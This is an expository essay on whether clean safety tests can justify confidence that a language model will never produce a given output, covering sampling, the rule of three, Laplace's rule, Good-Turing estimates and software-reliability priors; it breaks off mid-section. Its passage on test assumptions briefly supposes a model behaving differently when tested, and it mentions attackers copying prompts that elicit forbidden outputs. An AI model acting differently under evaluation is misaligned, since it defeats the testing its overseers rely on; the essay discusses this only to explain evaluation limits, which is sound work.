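# Prior beliefs about a model's outputs: can we be confident that an output never seen in testing will never occur?

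## What it means to say a model will never produce an output

A language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Such models now answer questions, write software and carry out tasks on computers, and OpenAI alone has more than a billion active users, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* (2026). People who build, test or use a model often come to believe that it will never produce a certain output. For example, they may believe it will never switch into Welsh halfway through an invoice, or never give a stranger working instructions for a nerve agent. Tests only partly support such a belief. Testers see a few thousand outputs, perhaps a few million, out of an astronomically large number of possible ones, and the rest of their confidence comes from what they already believed about the model. Whether that confidence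 is justified depends first on what they mean by "never", which in turn depends on how a model produces text.

### From scores to text

*Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) defines a language model as a system that takes some text and assigns a probability to each possible next word. More precisely, the model assigns probabilities to tokens, which are words or parts of words from a fixed list called the vocabulary. To write an answer, the software picks a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the model on the longer text, repeating until it picks a token that marks the end.

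The probabilities start out as scores. For each token $i$ the network computes a real number $z_i$, the token's logit, and a function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

Here $T$ is the temperature, a positive number set by whoever runs the model. Jurafsky and Martin give a toy example with four words that might follow "So long and thanks for". Logits of 1.2 for "all", 0.9 for "the", 0.1 for "your" and −0.5 for "that" become probabilities of 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08 at temperature 1. Lowering the temperature makes the most likely word even more likely, so "all" rises to 0.59 at temperature 0.5 and 0.95 at 0.1. The textbook rounds the probabilities of "your" and "that" at 0.1 to 0, but the formula gives about $1.6 \times 10^{-5}$ and $4 \times 10^{-8}$. Because an exponential is always positive, softmax gives every token in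 the vocabulary some chance at every step, however absurd the token, unless its probability is so small that the computer rounds it to zero.

The rule for picking a token can then make some probabilities exactly zero. Under greedy decoding, the software always picks the token with the highest logit, so the same prompt always gets the same answer and every other answer to it has probability zero. Many services offer this as "temperature 0". The machine-learning writer Raschka points out that this name is only a convention, since using a temperature of 0 in the formula would require dividing by zero.

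Truncated sampling is a compromise between greedy decoding and drawing from the full list of tokens. The software removes the unlikely tokens, rescales the remaining probabilities so that they add up to 1, and draws from what is left. Top-k sampling keeps the $k$ most likely tokens. Top-p sampling keeps the smallest group of leading tokens whose probabilities add up to at least $p$. *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Holtzman et al., 2019) introduced top-p because the tail of the distribution holds tens of thousands of poor candidates that are individually improbable but together are drawn often enough to spoil a text. In Raschka's example, five tokens have probabilities 0.50, 0.25, 0.15, 0.07 and 0.03. Keeping the top three changes their probabilities to roughly 0.556, 0.278 and 0.167 and sets the other two to zero.

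These zeros are real, but each applies only at a single step. The software recalculates the allowed tokens at every step from the text so far, so a token excluded after one prompt may be the most likely one after another. The zeros can also exclude sensible text. Hewitt, Manning and Liang (2022), in *Truncation Sampling as Language Model Desmoothing*, found that the older model GPT-2 gives "Trump" a probability of 0.96 after a document's opening word "Donald", so top-p sampling at 0.95 excludes every other next token. GPT-2 could probably still write "Donald Duck" if the prompt were about cartoons.

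### The size of the output space

The output space is the set of all texts or actions a model could produce. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, the number of different texts exactly 200 tokens long (a longish paragraph) is

$$100{,}000^{200} = (10^5)^{200} = 10^{1000}.$$

The choice of vocabulary size has little effect on the exponent. Some small research models have about 48,000 tokens, and the tutorial *Tokenization* gives about 248,000 for Qwen3.5, but the exponent is near 1,000 in both cases. A machine that had checked a trillion texts every second since the Big Bang would have checked fewer than $10^{30}$ of them. Most of the $10^{1000}$ texts are gibberish, but even if only two continuations made sense at each step, there would still be about $10^{60}$ sensible texts. These counts are for a single prompt, and there are at least as many possible prompts as answers.

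Nobody will ever prove that a model never produces an output by checking its outputs one at a time. Tests are still useful, even though they cover essentially none of the possible outputs. A pollster who asks a thousand voters learns a good deal about an electorate of a hundred million, because a random sample shows how often an answer comes up if the answer is common enough. But Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, note that when an output's probability is well below $1/n$, a sample of $n$ answers will almost never contain it, and will look the same whether the true probability is $10^{-10}$ or $10^{-20}$. An output is rare if its probability is this low relative to the amount of testing that is feasible.

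### Impossible, rare, or absent from the log

Someone who says that a model will never produce an output may mean that the output's probability is exactly zero. This is false of nearly any text when the software samples from the full softmax distribution. It can be true under greedy decoding or truncation, but only for a given prompt, so a claim about all prompts requires ruling out the output for each one. Engineers can also build decoders that make a chosen output impossible. In other cases, most people who say "impossible" would probably accept a weaker claim if pressed.

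The weaker claim concerns a rate. Wu and Hilton, working with the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that studies the theory of AI safety, set it out formally. Take a distribution $\mathcal{D}$ over inputs, a model $M$, and a property $C$ that equals 1 when an output has the feature in question and 0 otherwise. The rate is then

$$p = \Pr_{x \sim \mathcal{D}}[C(M(x)) = 1]$$

and "never" becomes the claim that $p$ lies below some bound, perhaps $10^{-9}$. A great deal hangs on $\mathcal{D}$, the input distribution, meaning the stated population of prompts over which the probability holds. One and the same model may have a minute rate on billing questions from ordinary customers and a much higher one on prompts from people who are trying to break it. Wu and Hilton give this as a reason to care about minute rates in the first place, since inputs that were rare in training can become common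 once somebody goes looking for them. A rate without an input distribution attached means very little.

An operator usually wants to know something more concrete: will this output turn up in the $N$ uses the model is going to see? If the uses are independent, and each has the same probability $p$ of producing the output, the chance of at least one occurrence is

$$1 - (1-p)^N.$$

To see why, note that $1-p$ is the chance that a single use is clean, and $(1-p)^N$ the chance that all of them are. For $p = 10^{-6}$ the formula gives:

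| Uses | Average number of occurrences | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| A thousand | 0.001 | 0.1% |
| A million | 1 | 63% |
| A billion | 1,000 | Practically 100% (the chance of none is about $10^{-434}$) |

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) uses the same figures as the middle row, a million queries a day and a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful output per query, and arrives at one harmful output a day. That is correct as an average, but about 37% of days would have none and some would have two or three.

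By mid-2025 people were sending ChatGPT about 2.5 billion messages a day, according to the United Nations University's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*, so a billion uses took less than ten hours. Evaluation sets typically contain hundreds to thousands of queries (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025, *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*). A model that produces an output with probability $p = 10^{-6}$ per use has a 99.9% chance of passing a thousand tests without producing it, but almost no chance of getting through its first day at ChatGPT's volume. For a 99% chance that the output never occurs in a billion uses, $p$ would have to be about $10^{-11}$ or less. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, already treat probabilities between $10^{-9}$ and $10^{-5}$ as too small to estimate by naive sampling,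 which means running the model many times and counting.

The formula also makes real deployments look somewhat safer than they are, because uses aren't independent draws from a fixed population. When somebody finds a prompt that produces a forbidden answer, other people copy it, and $p$ goes up.

### Chance in the prompt and chance in the answer

A single use of a model involves chance in two places. One is which prompt arrives. The other, unless the decoding is greedy, is which answer the software happens to draw for that prompt. Jones and colleagues call the probability that a given prompt yields the behaviour its elicitation probability. If the prompts in a deployment have elicitation probabilities $p_1, \dots, p_n$, and each gets one answer, the chance of at least one occurrence becomes

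$$1 - \prod_{i=1}^{n}(1-p_i),$$

which reduces to the earlier formula when all the $p_i$ are equal.

An overall rate of one in a million can describe two very different models. In one, a single prompt in a million produces the output every time and the rest never do. In the other, every prompt produces it once in a million answers. Testing a thousand randomly chosen prompts with one answer each will not distinguish these models. But an attacker who finds the bad prompt for the first model can get the output on demand, while an attacker using the second must sample a million answers on average to get it, and the defender has no suspicious prompt to block.

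Research on rare outputs has studied randomness both in the prompts and in the sampling of answers. Wu and Hilton use greedy decoding, so only the prompts vary randomly in their experiments. Angell and colleagues hold the prompt fixed and sample many answers, and for some queries a harmful one appeared only after 10,000 or more samples. Testers who draw one answer per prompt would mostly record those queries as safe. A claim of "never" should therefore state the decoding settings as well as the input distribution, though in practice people often leave out both.

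### One string or a whole class

It also matters whether "the output" means one exact text or any text of a certain kind. A model's probability for an exact text is the product of its probabilities for the tokens, each given the ones before it, so it shrinks quickly as the text gets longer. If each of the 200 tokens in an answer had a probability of 0.9, the whole answer had a probability of $0.9^{200}$, or about $7 \times 10^{-10}$. A prediction that a model won't write a particular long text, word for word, is therefore nearly always right, even when the text is fairly predictable.

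Knowing that a model will never produce a particular text tells us little about whether it will produce other texts of the same class, because the probability of a class is the sum of the probabilities of its members. If a class contains $10^{300}$ harmful answers, each with probability $10^{-303}$, the model will produce one of them about once in a thousand tries, although any particular one chosen in advance would almost certainly never appear in the lifetime of the universe. People seem to find "it would never say *that*" convincing largely because they picture one vivid sentence, but the usual concern is whether the model will produce anything in the class.

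Classes of outputs are harder to define. For dangerous chemistry, Jones and colleagues used three stand-ins: the probability of one specific sentence of instructions, the probability of a telling keyword at its place in that sentence, and the probability that a freely sampled answer contains the keyword anywhere. The last is closest to what a safety team wants to know, but it takes the most compute to measure. *PosteriorBench* (2026), a benchmark for methods of finding rare behaviours, defines a behaviour as a set of transcripts and identifies them with simple text patterns, such as patterns for profanity. Text patterns can't identify a behaviour like "writes buggy code". Alignment Research Center's *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models* suggests asking GPT-4 to review the output and counting it as buggy if the review ends with a yes. This makes the class precise but changes it to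 "code that GPT-4 would call buggy". The same post acknowledges that single tokens, which Wu and Hilton studied, are the easy case, because a filter could block them. The behaviours people fear require long stretches of text or a series of actions in the world.

### Prior, likelihood and posterior

Bayes' rule is the standard way to combine what someone believed before testing with what the tests showed. The prior is the set of probabilities a person assigns to the competing hypotheses before seeing any results. The likelihood of a hypothesis is the probability of getting the observed results if that hypothesis were true. Multiplying each hypothesis's prior probability by its likelihood, then rescaling the products so that they add up to 1, gives the posterior, which is the set of probabilities after seeing the results.

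Suppose an engineer has retrained a customer-service model and thinks there is a 10% chance that the retraining left a fault, one that makes the model reply in the wrong language once in every hundred answers. Otherwise, the engineer supposes, it never does so. A hundred tests come back clean. If there is no fault, the likelihood of that result is 1. If there is one, the likelihood is $0.99^{100}$, about 0.37. The posterior probability of a fault is then

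$$\frac{0.1 \times 0.366}{0.1 \times 0.366 + 0.9 \times 1} \approx 0.039,$$

or just under 4%. A more pessimistic colleague who began at 50% would look at the same tests and end up at about 27%. Now let the suspected fault strike once in a million answers instead. A hundred clean tests are almost as likely with this fault as without it, and the engineer who started at 10% finishes at 9.999%. Practically all of the engineer's remaining confidence was there before the first test ran.

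(Papers on rare outputs also use these words in a narrower technical sense. In Wu and Hilton's paper a "prior" is a distribution over prompts, and the "posterior samples" of *PosteriorBench* are transcripts drawn from among those that show the behaviour. Neither has to do with anybody's beliefs about the model.)

It can be reasonable to be confident, before any testing, that a model will never produce a particular output. Suppose someone rolls a ten-sided die forty times and keeps the resulting digits secret. No test needs to check whether a model asked for a 40-digit number will produce that one. There are $10^{40}$ such numbers and nothing connects the model to the dice, so each attempt matches with probability $10^{-40}$, and the chance of a match in a trillion attempts is still only about $10^{-28}$. The same person may also feel sure that the model will never mock a grieving customer,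 which hasn't appeared in any test either. The two convictions may be hard to tell apart from the inside, but the second rests only on a general impression of what the model is like and how its makers trained it. Such an impression is sometimes good evidence, but it is hard to know when, because the tests can come back equally clean whether it is or not.

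## What clean tests show without a prior

Someone who distrusts general impressions of a model may want to rely on tests alone. A test is clean if the output in question did not appear in it. Several standard methods turn a run of clean tests into a number. They start from different premises, but all of them give little support to a claim like "never in a billion uses."

### The rule of three

As with uses, the chance that $n$ independent tests all come back clean is $(1-p)^n$. The larger the rate $p$ is, the more surprising a clean run would be. Setting the threshold for surprise at 5% and solving for $p$ gives

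$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

The approximation works because $\ln(1-p)$ is close to $-p$ when $p$ is small, and $\ln 0.05$ is about −2.996. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After $n$ clean tests, $3/n$ is a 95% upper confidence bound on the rate. For 99% confidence, the bound is $4.6/n$.

The 95% means that if the rate were above $3/n$, fewer than 5% of such test runs would be clean. It isn't the probability that the rate is below $3/n$, which would require a prior.

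Ten thousand clean tests give a bound of 0.0003, which allows up to 300,000 occurrences in a billion uses. Lowering the bound to $10^{-9}$ takes about three billion clean tests. Near-certainty over a billion uses requires a bound of $10^{-11}$, which takes about 300 billion. That is about four months of ChatGPT's entire traffic at its mid-2025 volume, and a person or program would have to check every answer.

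Real test suites are far smaller. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) applied the rule to eight suites of safety-testing prompts. If a model gave no harmful answers to the 520 prompts of AdvBench, a popular suite of harmful requests, the upper bound on its rate of harmful answers would be 0.57%. For the largest suite, which has 2,100 items, the bound would be 0.14%. A model that gives a harmful answer once in a thousand prompts would pass a 520-prompt suite 59% of the time.

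Kaur also calculated how far a clean result should shift anyone's opinion, whatever that opinion was beforehand. The calculation takes two hypotheses, one with twice the harm rate of the other, and divides the likelihood of a clean run under the worse hypothesis by its likelihood under the better one. With 520 prompts and rates of 1% and 0.5%, a clean run cuts the odds on the worse hypothesis by a factor of about 14. With rates of 0.1% and 0.05% it cuts them by only about a quarter, and with rates of one in 100,000 and one in 200,000 by about a quarter of one percent. Such suites are therefore good evidence about common failures but almost no evidence about very rare ones.

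### Laplace's rule of succession

The rule of three puts a bound on the rate but gives no probability that the next use, or the next billion, will be clean. The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace derived one in the eighteenth century by treating every value of $p$ between 0 and 1 as equally likely beforehand. The chance that the first $n$ tests are all clean is then the average of $(1-p)^n$ over all those values:

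$$\int_0^1 (1-p)^n\,dp = \frac{1}{n+1}.$$

By the same calculation, the chance that the first $n+N$ are all clean is $1/(n+N+1)$. Dividing the second by the first gives the chance that $N$ further uses are clean, given that $n$ tests were:

$$\frac{n+1}{n+N+1}.$$

After $n$ clean tests, the probability that the next use is clean is $(n+1)/(n+2)$, by Laplace's rule of succession. After 10,000 clean tests this probability is 0.9999, but the probability that the next billion uses are all clean is about $10^{-5}$.

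Laplace's own example, quoted in *The Rule of Succession* (Zabell, 1989), was the sunrise. The sun had risen on each of the 1,826,213 days in 5,000 years of history, so he put the odds on its rising tomorrow at 1,826,214 to 1. People have mocked this calculation ever since. The longer formula looks stranger still, because it gives only about an even chance that the sun will rise every day for the next 5,000 years. *J. B. S. Haldane's Rule of Succession* (Wagenmakers, Zabell and Gronau, 2023) quotes the Victorian logician Augustus De Morgan, who worked a smaller case. If 100 instances have all gone one way and 1,000 remain, the odds are 1,000 to 101 against all the rest doing the same. De Morgan accepted the arithmetic but regarded the resulting probability that a pattern will continue as a minimum, which other knowledge could raise.

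Strictly speaking, Laplace's rule does use a prior, and a fairly strong one. It treats all rates as equally likely, which gives rates below one in a million a prior probability of one in a million and gives a rate of exactly zero no weight. Few people think about language models that way. The rule is still useful for showing what the tests would support for someone who had almost nothing else to go on.

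| Clean tests | 95% upper bound on the rate | Occurrences in a billion uses at that bound | Chance of a billion clean uses under Laplace's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 3,000,000 | 0.0001% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 300,000 | 0.001% |
| A million | 0.0003% | 3,000 | 0.1% |
| A billion | $3 \times 10^{-9}$ | 3 | 50% |
| Three billion | $10^{-9}$ | 1 | 75% |

### Lessons from aircraft software

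Engineers ran into this problem long before anyone worried about chatbots. Rules for civil aircraft call for fewer than $10^{-9}$ catastrophic failures per hour of operation, and in the early 1990s several researchers asked whether anyone could show that a piece of software met such a target. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, considered a program that has run for $t_0$ hours without failing. They assumed that failures arrive at random at a constant average rate $\lambda$, and chose a flat prior over all positive values of $\lambda$ to represent an observer who knows nothing. After the clean hours, the probability density of $\lambda$ is $t_0 e^{-\lambda t_0}$. A program with failure rate $\lambda$ survives a further $t$ hours with probability $e^{-\lambda t}$, and averaging over $\lambda$ gives

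$$\int_0^\infty e^{-\lambda t}\, t_0 e^{-\lambda t_0}\,d\lambda = \frac{t_0}{t_0+t}.$$

This is Laplace's longer formula with hours in place of tests. Setting $t = t_0$ gives one half, so after a thousand clean hours, the odds are even that the next thousand will also be clean. An observer who wants even odds of a billion clean hours must first observe a billion clean hours, which takes about 114,000 years.

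Before using the flat prior, Littlewood and Strigini considered another common way to express ignorance, a prior proportional to $1/\lambda$. It works well once some failures have occurred, but after zero failures, the case that matters here, the resulting probabilities don't add up to a finite total, so it gives no prediction. They acknowledged that people could quibble over how to represent ignorance, but argued that a different choice wouldn't close a gap of several orders of magnitude.

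They also worked out what an observer would need to believe beforehand for a feasible test to be enough. Suppose the program must have at least an even chance of running for a million hours without failure, and it has run cleanly for a thousand. In one of their examples, the observer ends up giving it exactly a 50% chance, but only after starting at 46%, so the thousand clean hours added four percentage points.

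Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, came to a similar conclusion at NASA without using priors. They considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight, or about $10^{10}$ hours between failures on average. Testing one copy until it failed once would take an average of 1.14 million years, and testing 10,000 copies side by side would take 114 years. Fixing bugs during testing doesn't make the method practical, because the easy bugs show up first and each later one takes longer to find. Extending the trend from one experimental program, they estimated that reaching the target would require removing 23 bugs, and that finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

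Language models are easier to test in one respect, because a company can run thousands of copies at once. ChatGPT's traffic shows that billions of answers a day are technically possible. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, noted that cheap computing had made very long simulated tests feasible, and they denied ever having set a fixed numerical limit on what testing could establish. But a popular model also has to get through far more uses without producing the output. Companies also replace their models often, and clean tests of the old version count for the new one only if the two are alike in the relevant way, which those tests can't show.

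### The total probability of everything unseen

Testers often want to know the chance that the next answer will be of any kind not seen in testing, rather than one particular kind. That chance may not be tiny even if each unseen kind is extremely rare, because there may be many of them. Software faults seem to work this way. In data on large systems that Littlewood and Strigini cite, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. A system with 5,000 such faults would fail about once a year.

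The Good–Turing estimate of this total is the number of types that appear exactly once among $n$ observations, divided by $n$. Alan Turing devised it while working on the Enigma cipher in the Second World War, and I. J. Good published it in 1953.

Suppose a tester draws 1,000 answers from a customer-service model and sorts them by what they do, such as explaining a refund or tracing a parcel. Of these, 988 belong to types that appear at least twice, and the other 12 are each the only one of their type. The estimated chance that the next answer is of a new type is then 12/1,000, or 1.2%.

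The number of types a tester has seen exactly once can be used to estimate the chance that the next draw is a new type. If a type has probability $p$, the chance that it is absent from $n$ draws and then turns up on the next is $(1-p)^n p$. The chance that it appears exactly once in $n+1$ draws is $(n+1)\,p\,(1-p)^n$, since its one appearance could come at any of the $n+1$ positions. Summed over all types, the expected number of types that appear once in $n+1$ draws, divided by $n+1$, is exactly the expected probability of drawing a new type after $n$ draws. Using $n$ in place of $n+1$ makes little difference in a large sample.

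*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) gives an error guarantee for the estimate. With probability at least $1-\gamma$, the estimate is within

$$\frac{1}{n} + 2.42\sqrt{\frac{\ln(4/\gamma)}{n}}$$

of the true unseen total. For 1,000 answers and 95% confidence this comes to 16 percentage points, which swamps an estimate of 1.2%. For a million answers it is about half a point. The guarantee has to hold for every possible distribution, so the actual error will usually be much smaller, but getting the guaranteed error down to $10^{-9}$ would take more than $10^{19}$ answers.

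In *Conformal Prediction Beyond the Seen*, Noorani, Kiyani and colleagues (2025) asked a model the same question repeatedly and used the Good–Turing estimate to judge whether the correct answer might be one the model had not yet given. *Forking* (2026) used the estimate to predict how often new text would continue a familiar phrase in a way not found in the training text. Both the estimated and actual rates fell as phrases became more common, but the estimates were too low overall.

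Good–Turing is of limited help in judging whether a model will never produce a particular output, because it estimates the total probability of all unseen types and can't divide that total among them. The 1.2% might be spread over 12,000 types at one in a million each, and mocking a grieving customer might be one of those types or might have no probability at all. Noorani and colleagues' method has the same limit because it puts every answer the model hasn't given under a single label, "Everything Else". The 1.2% is also a looser upper bound on one named output than the 0.3% that the rule of three gives for the same 1,000 answers. *Partitioning the Sample Space for a More Precise Shannon Entropy Estimation* (2025) treats estimating the number of unseen types as a separate problem, but dividing the total by that number would only give an average.

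The estimated chance of seeing something new also depends on how finely the tester sorts outputs. If every distinct text is its own type, nearly all long answers appear exactly once, and the estimate is close to 100%. That is correct, since the next long answer will almost certainly be a new text, but it is no cause for alarm. Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026), in *Blind-Spot Mass*, found a similar effect in data from motion sensors worn on the body. The share of situations with fewer than five examples grew as they split 14 activities into 78 combinations of activity, sensor tilt and intensity, and it reached about 95% under a still finer division. Anyone who states the chance of "something new" therefore needs to list what counts as different.

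### Three assumptions behind the numbers

All of these methods assume that the test prompts come from the same distribution as prompts in real use. This is usually false for safety tests, often by design. Kaur compared two popular suites of harmful prompts with 9,089 real queries to chatbots and found that the suites' prompts resembled one another more than three times as closely as they resembled the queries. If the test prompts are harder than real ones, the rate in use may be lower than the formula suggests. But without some link between the two populations, the tests place no bound on that rate. The output might appear on nearly every prompt of a kind that users send but testers never tried. The link also fails if a model behaves differently when it is being tested.

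Another assumption is that the tests are independent. Testers often write a few dozen templates and vary the wording, so a model that handles one variant well will probably handle the others well too. A standard correction divides the number of tests by $1+(m-1)\rho$, where $m$ is the number of prompts per family and $\rho$ is the correlation within a family. With 25 prompts per family and a correlation of 0.1, 10,000 tests carry about as much information as 2,900 independent ones, and the upper bound rises from 0.03% to roughly 0.1%. Kaur treats this as a rough guide and recommends modelling the dependence directly. By this reckoning, an expert who spends a day attacking a model with a hundred prompts, choosing each based on the last reply, has run one trial.

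Finally, the person or program judging the tests has to recognise the output when it appears. If the judge catches only a fraction $s$ of the real cases, a clean record bounds $sp$ instead of $p$, and the rule of three becomes $3/(sn)$. A judge that misses half the cases therefore doubles the bound. If the judge can't recognise the output in Welsh, no number of clean tests can bound the rate of Welsh cases. Medical trials have the same problem. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* tells reviewers to ask how thoroughly researchers looked for side effects when a trial reports none.

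Judges also have to agree on what counts as a failure, because the same set of answers can be clean under one definition and not under another. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) reports failure rates under three definitions. The narrowest counts only harmful answers, the next adds any failure to refuse, and the broadest adds gibberish.

False alarms also become a problem at the scale these formulas require. If an automated judge wrongly flags one harmless answer in a million, three billion tests will produce about 3,000 flags even if the model never produces the output, and someone has to read them all before calling the run clean.

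## How a prior belief in "never" changes the inference

Under Laplace's rule, 10,000 clean tests leave a chance of only about $10^{-5}$ that the next billion uses are all clean, and that chance shrinks towards zero as the number of future uses grows. The claim that the output will never appear, however long people use the model, has probability zero both before and after the tests. This is because a flat prior gives each interval of rates a probability equal to its width, so the single point $p = 0$ has probability zero. More tests can't change this, because Bayes' rule multiplies that zero by a likelihood. The same is true of every smooth prior, including one that strongly favours low rates.

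### Giving the law a probability of its own

The philosopher C. D. Broad described a version of this problem in 1918. As *J. B. S. Haldane's Contribution to the Bayes Factor Hypothesis Test* (2015) recounts, Broad considered finite populations and treated every possible make-up as equally likely. Under that assumption, a general law about the population can't become probable until someone has sampled nearly all of it. Scientists didn't reason this way, since they trusted simple laws after checking a tiny share of the cases.

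Dorothy Wrinch and Harold Jeffreys proposed a remedy in 1921, which was to give the law itself some prior probability. Applied to a model's outputs, the law is that the rate is exactly zero, and its prior probability $\theta$ is the mass at zero. Suppose the remaining $1-\theta$ is spread evenly over all other rates. If the law holds, $n$ clean tests have probability 1. If it doesn't, they have probability $1/(n+1)$, as in the derivation of Laplace's rule. The odds on the law after the tests are therefore

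$$\frac{\theta}{1-\theta} \times (n+1).$$

The factor $n+1$ is the Bayes factor, the amount by which the evidence multiplies the odds. Someone who starts at 50% and sees 10,000 clean tests ends at 99.99%, and gives about the same probability to a billion further clean uses. The chance that the very next test shows the output is about $10^{-8}$, compared with $10^{-4}$ under Laplace's rule. (The geneticist J. B. S. Haldane published a formula for this last quantity in 1932, but Wagenmakers and colleagues point out that he got its numerator wrong, so that even a person certain of the law would have expected exceptions.)

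*Harold Jeffreys's Theory of Probability Revisited* (2008) explains that Jeffreys treated the extreme values separately because he distinguished a population made uniform by a general rule from one that merely happens to be uniform. For example, a model might never produce an output because the software blocks it. This possibility deserves its own probability, and it gives no reason to think that a rate of 0.3 is equally likely.

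The remedy can work suspiciously well, however. Someone who gives the law a prior probability of only 1% would be 99% sure of it after the same 10,000 tests. The flat part of the prior is responsible. It gives rates below one in 10,000 only a one-in-10,000 share of the non-zero possibilities, so nearly every alternative to "never" is a rate that the tests would have exposed. Wagenmakers and colleagues also analyse alternatives that lie closer to the law. In the present setting, these correspond to spreading the non-zero rates according to the density $\alpha(1-p)^{\alpha-1}$, which has an average of $1/(\alpha+1)$. The Bayes factor is then

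$$1 + \frac{n}{\alpha}.$$

With $\alpha = 1$, this is the flat case again. When $\alpha$ is one million, the average non-zero rate is about one in a million, and 10,000 clean tests multiply the odds on "never" by just 1.01, so the person who began at 50% ends at 50.2%. A prior belief in "never" therefore has two parts, the probability that the rate is zero and an opinion about how large the rate would be otherwise, but people usually state only the first.

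Some philosophers accepted a probability of zero for the law. Rudolf Carnap, who tried to build a logic of inductive reasoning, found in 1950 that universal laws had zero probability in his system if the universe contained infinitely many things. He argued that people who rely on a law don't need it to be true everywhere. An engineer building a bridge needs it to hold for that bridge, or perhaps for all the bridges anyone will build in the next thousand years, and a claim about a limited number of cases can become highly probable. This argument works well when the future cases are few compared with the past ones. It is less reassuring to the operator of a popular model, who needs a billion cases to go well after a few thousand tests.

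In the 1960s Jaakko Hintikka changed Carnap's system so that laws could become probable. He started from a fixed list of $K$ kinds of things and gave some prior probability to every hypothesis about which of them exist. There are $2^K - 1$ such hypotheses, leaving out the empty universe. If observers keep seeing the same few kinds, the probability gradually concentrates on the hypothesis that no others exist. A parameter sets how many observations this takes, and if it goes to infinity, laws get zero probability again, as in Carnap's system. Hintikka showed that a coherent system can give laws positive probability, but not how much any particular law should get. His method also needs the list of kinds in advance, which is awkward for a tester worried about outputs that nobody has thought of.

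The statistician Dennis Lindley proposed a rule that narrows the choice of prior without settling it, which is to keep priors of exactly 0 and 1 for statements that are logically false or true. He called it Cromwell's rule, after a 1650 letter in which Oliver Cromwell begged the Church of Scotland to "think it possible that you may be mistaken". Lindley wanted to leave a little probability, perhaps one in a million, for the moon being made of green cheese, because otherwise an army of astronauts returning with samples of the cheese would not change one's opinion. Likewise, an engineer who is 100% certain that a model never swears at customers would have to dismiss a genuine transcript of it swearing. A flat prior breaks the rule in the other direction, because it gives zero probability to a rate of exactly zero, and no number of clean tests can raise that. Giving a rate of exactly zero a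 probability strictly between 0 and 1 avoids both mistakes.

### The probability of perfection

Engineers who assess critical software use the same idea under the name "probability of perfection". For Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues (2015), in *Conservative Claims about the Probability of Perfection of Software-based Systems*, a perfect program is one that will never fail in a particular operating environment, however long it runs. The appeal of the idea lies in what happens over a long life. Suppose the mass at zero is $\theta$. The chance of $N$ clean uses is

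$$\theta + (1-\theta)\,\mathbb{E}\left[(1-p)^N \mid p>0\right],$$

where the second term averages over the possible non-zero rates. This term can't be negative, so the total can't fall below $\theta$. Someone who is 99% sure that the rate is zero can be at least 99% sure of a clean record over a hundred uses or a trillion. Confidence in a low rate wears out, by contrast, since each tenfold increase in use calls for a rate ten times lower.

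A high probability that software is fault-free doesn't establish how often it would fail if it did have a fault. Strigini and Povyakalo (2013), in *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions*, consider aircraft software with a 90% chance of containing no catastrophic fault. This could formally satisfy the rule that catastrophic failures should not be expected in the life of an aircraft type. But if the software would fail on one flight in a hundred when it did have such a fault, nobody would want to fly on it. They conclude that an assessor also needs some evidence that the failure rate would be low even if the software were faulty.

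A given program either is perfect or isn't, so its "probability of perfection" can simply express how strongly an assessor believes that it is perfect. *Conservative Claims for the Probability of Perfection of a Software-based System* (Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, 2018) also defines it as the chance, $\theta$, that a program is perfect if it is drawn from all those that a particular development process might have produced for the same task. An assessor can then learn about $\theta$ from the record of earlier programs built in the same way, though that record only shows that they have not failed yet.

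The engineers intended this reasoning for simple software. They can defend a claim of perfection by pointing to a design simple enough to get right, but if they claim one failure in a billion hours, they more or less concede that the software has faults. Sampling from a language model's full softmax distribution gives almost every text a positive probability, so for most outputs, the prior probability that the output can never occur should be close to zero. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, reach a similar conclusion about self-driving cars, whose control software is complex and depends heavily on machine learning.

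One way around this is to put the prior mass on rates that are negligible rather than zero. If someone is 90% sure that the rate is at most $10^{-12}$, the chance of a billion uses without the output is at least $0.9 \times (1-10^{-12})^{10^9}$, or about 89.9%, close to the 90% that a true zero would give. Over a trillion uses, though, this lower bound falls to 33%. The bound on the rate therefore has to be small compared with one over the number of uses, and people who say a language model will "never" produce an output presumably mean something like this.

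Another way is to put a simple checker after a complicated system. Zhao and colleagues describe a result by Littlewood and Rushby for such pairs. If the main system fails with probability $p_A$ on each use, and the checker has probability $q_B$ of being imperfect, the pair fails on a random use with probability at most $p_A \times q_B$. For example, if a model writes a forbidden product name once in 10,000 answers, and a text filter with a 1% chance of containing any fault checks its output, the name would get through at most once in a million uses on average. The multiplication is valid if, given those two numbers, the main system's failures are independent of whether the checker is perfect. The average combines a 99% chance that the name never gets through with a 1% chance that it might get through every time the model writes it. A filter for a fixed name might plausibly be perfect, but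 one for "anything cruel" almost certainly isn't.

### How far clean tests can raise the belief

An assessor who can state a prior probability that the output's rate is exactly zero still needs a full distribution over the non-zero rates to apply Bayes' rule, and few people have one. Conservative Bayesian inference requires the assessor to state only a few beliefs. Of all the priors consistent with those beliefs, it uses the one that leads to the most pessimistic conclusion.

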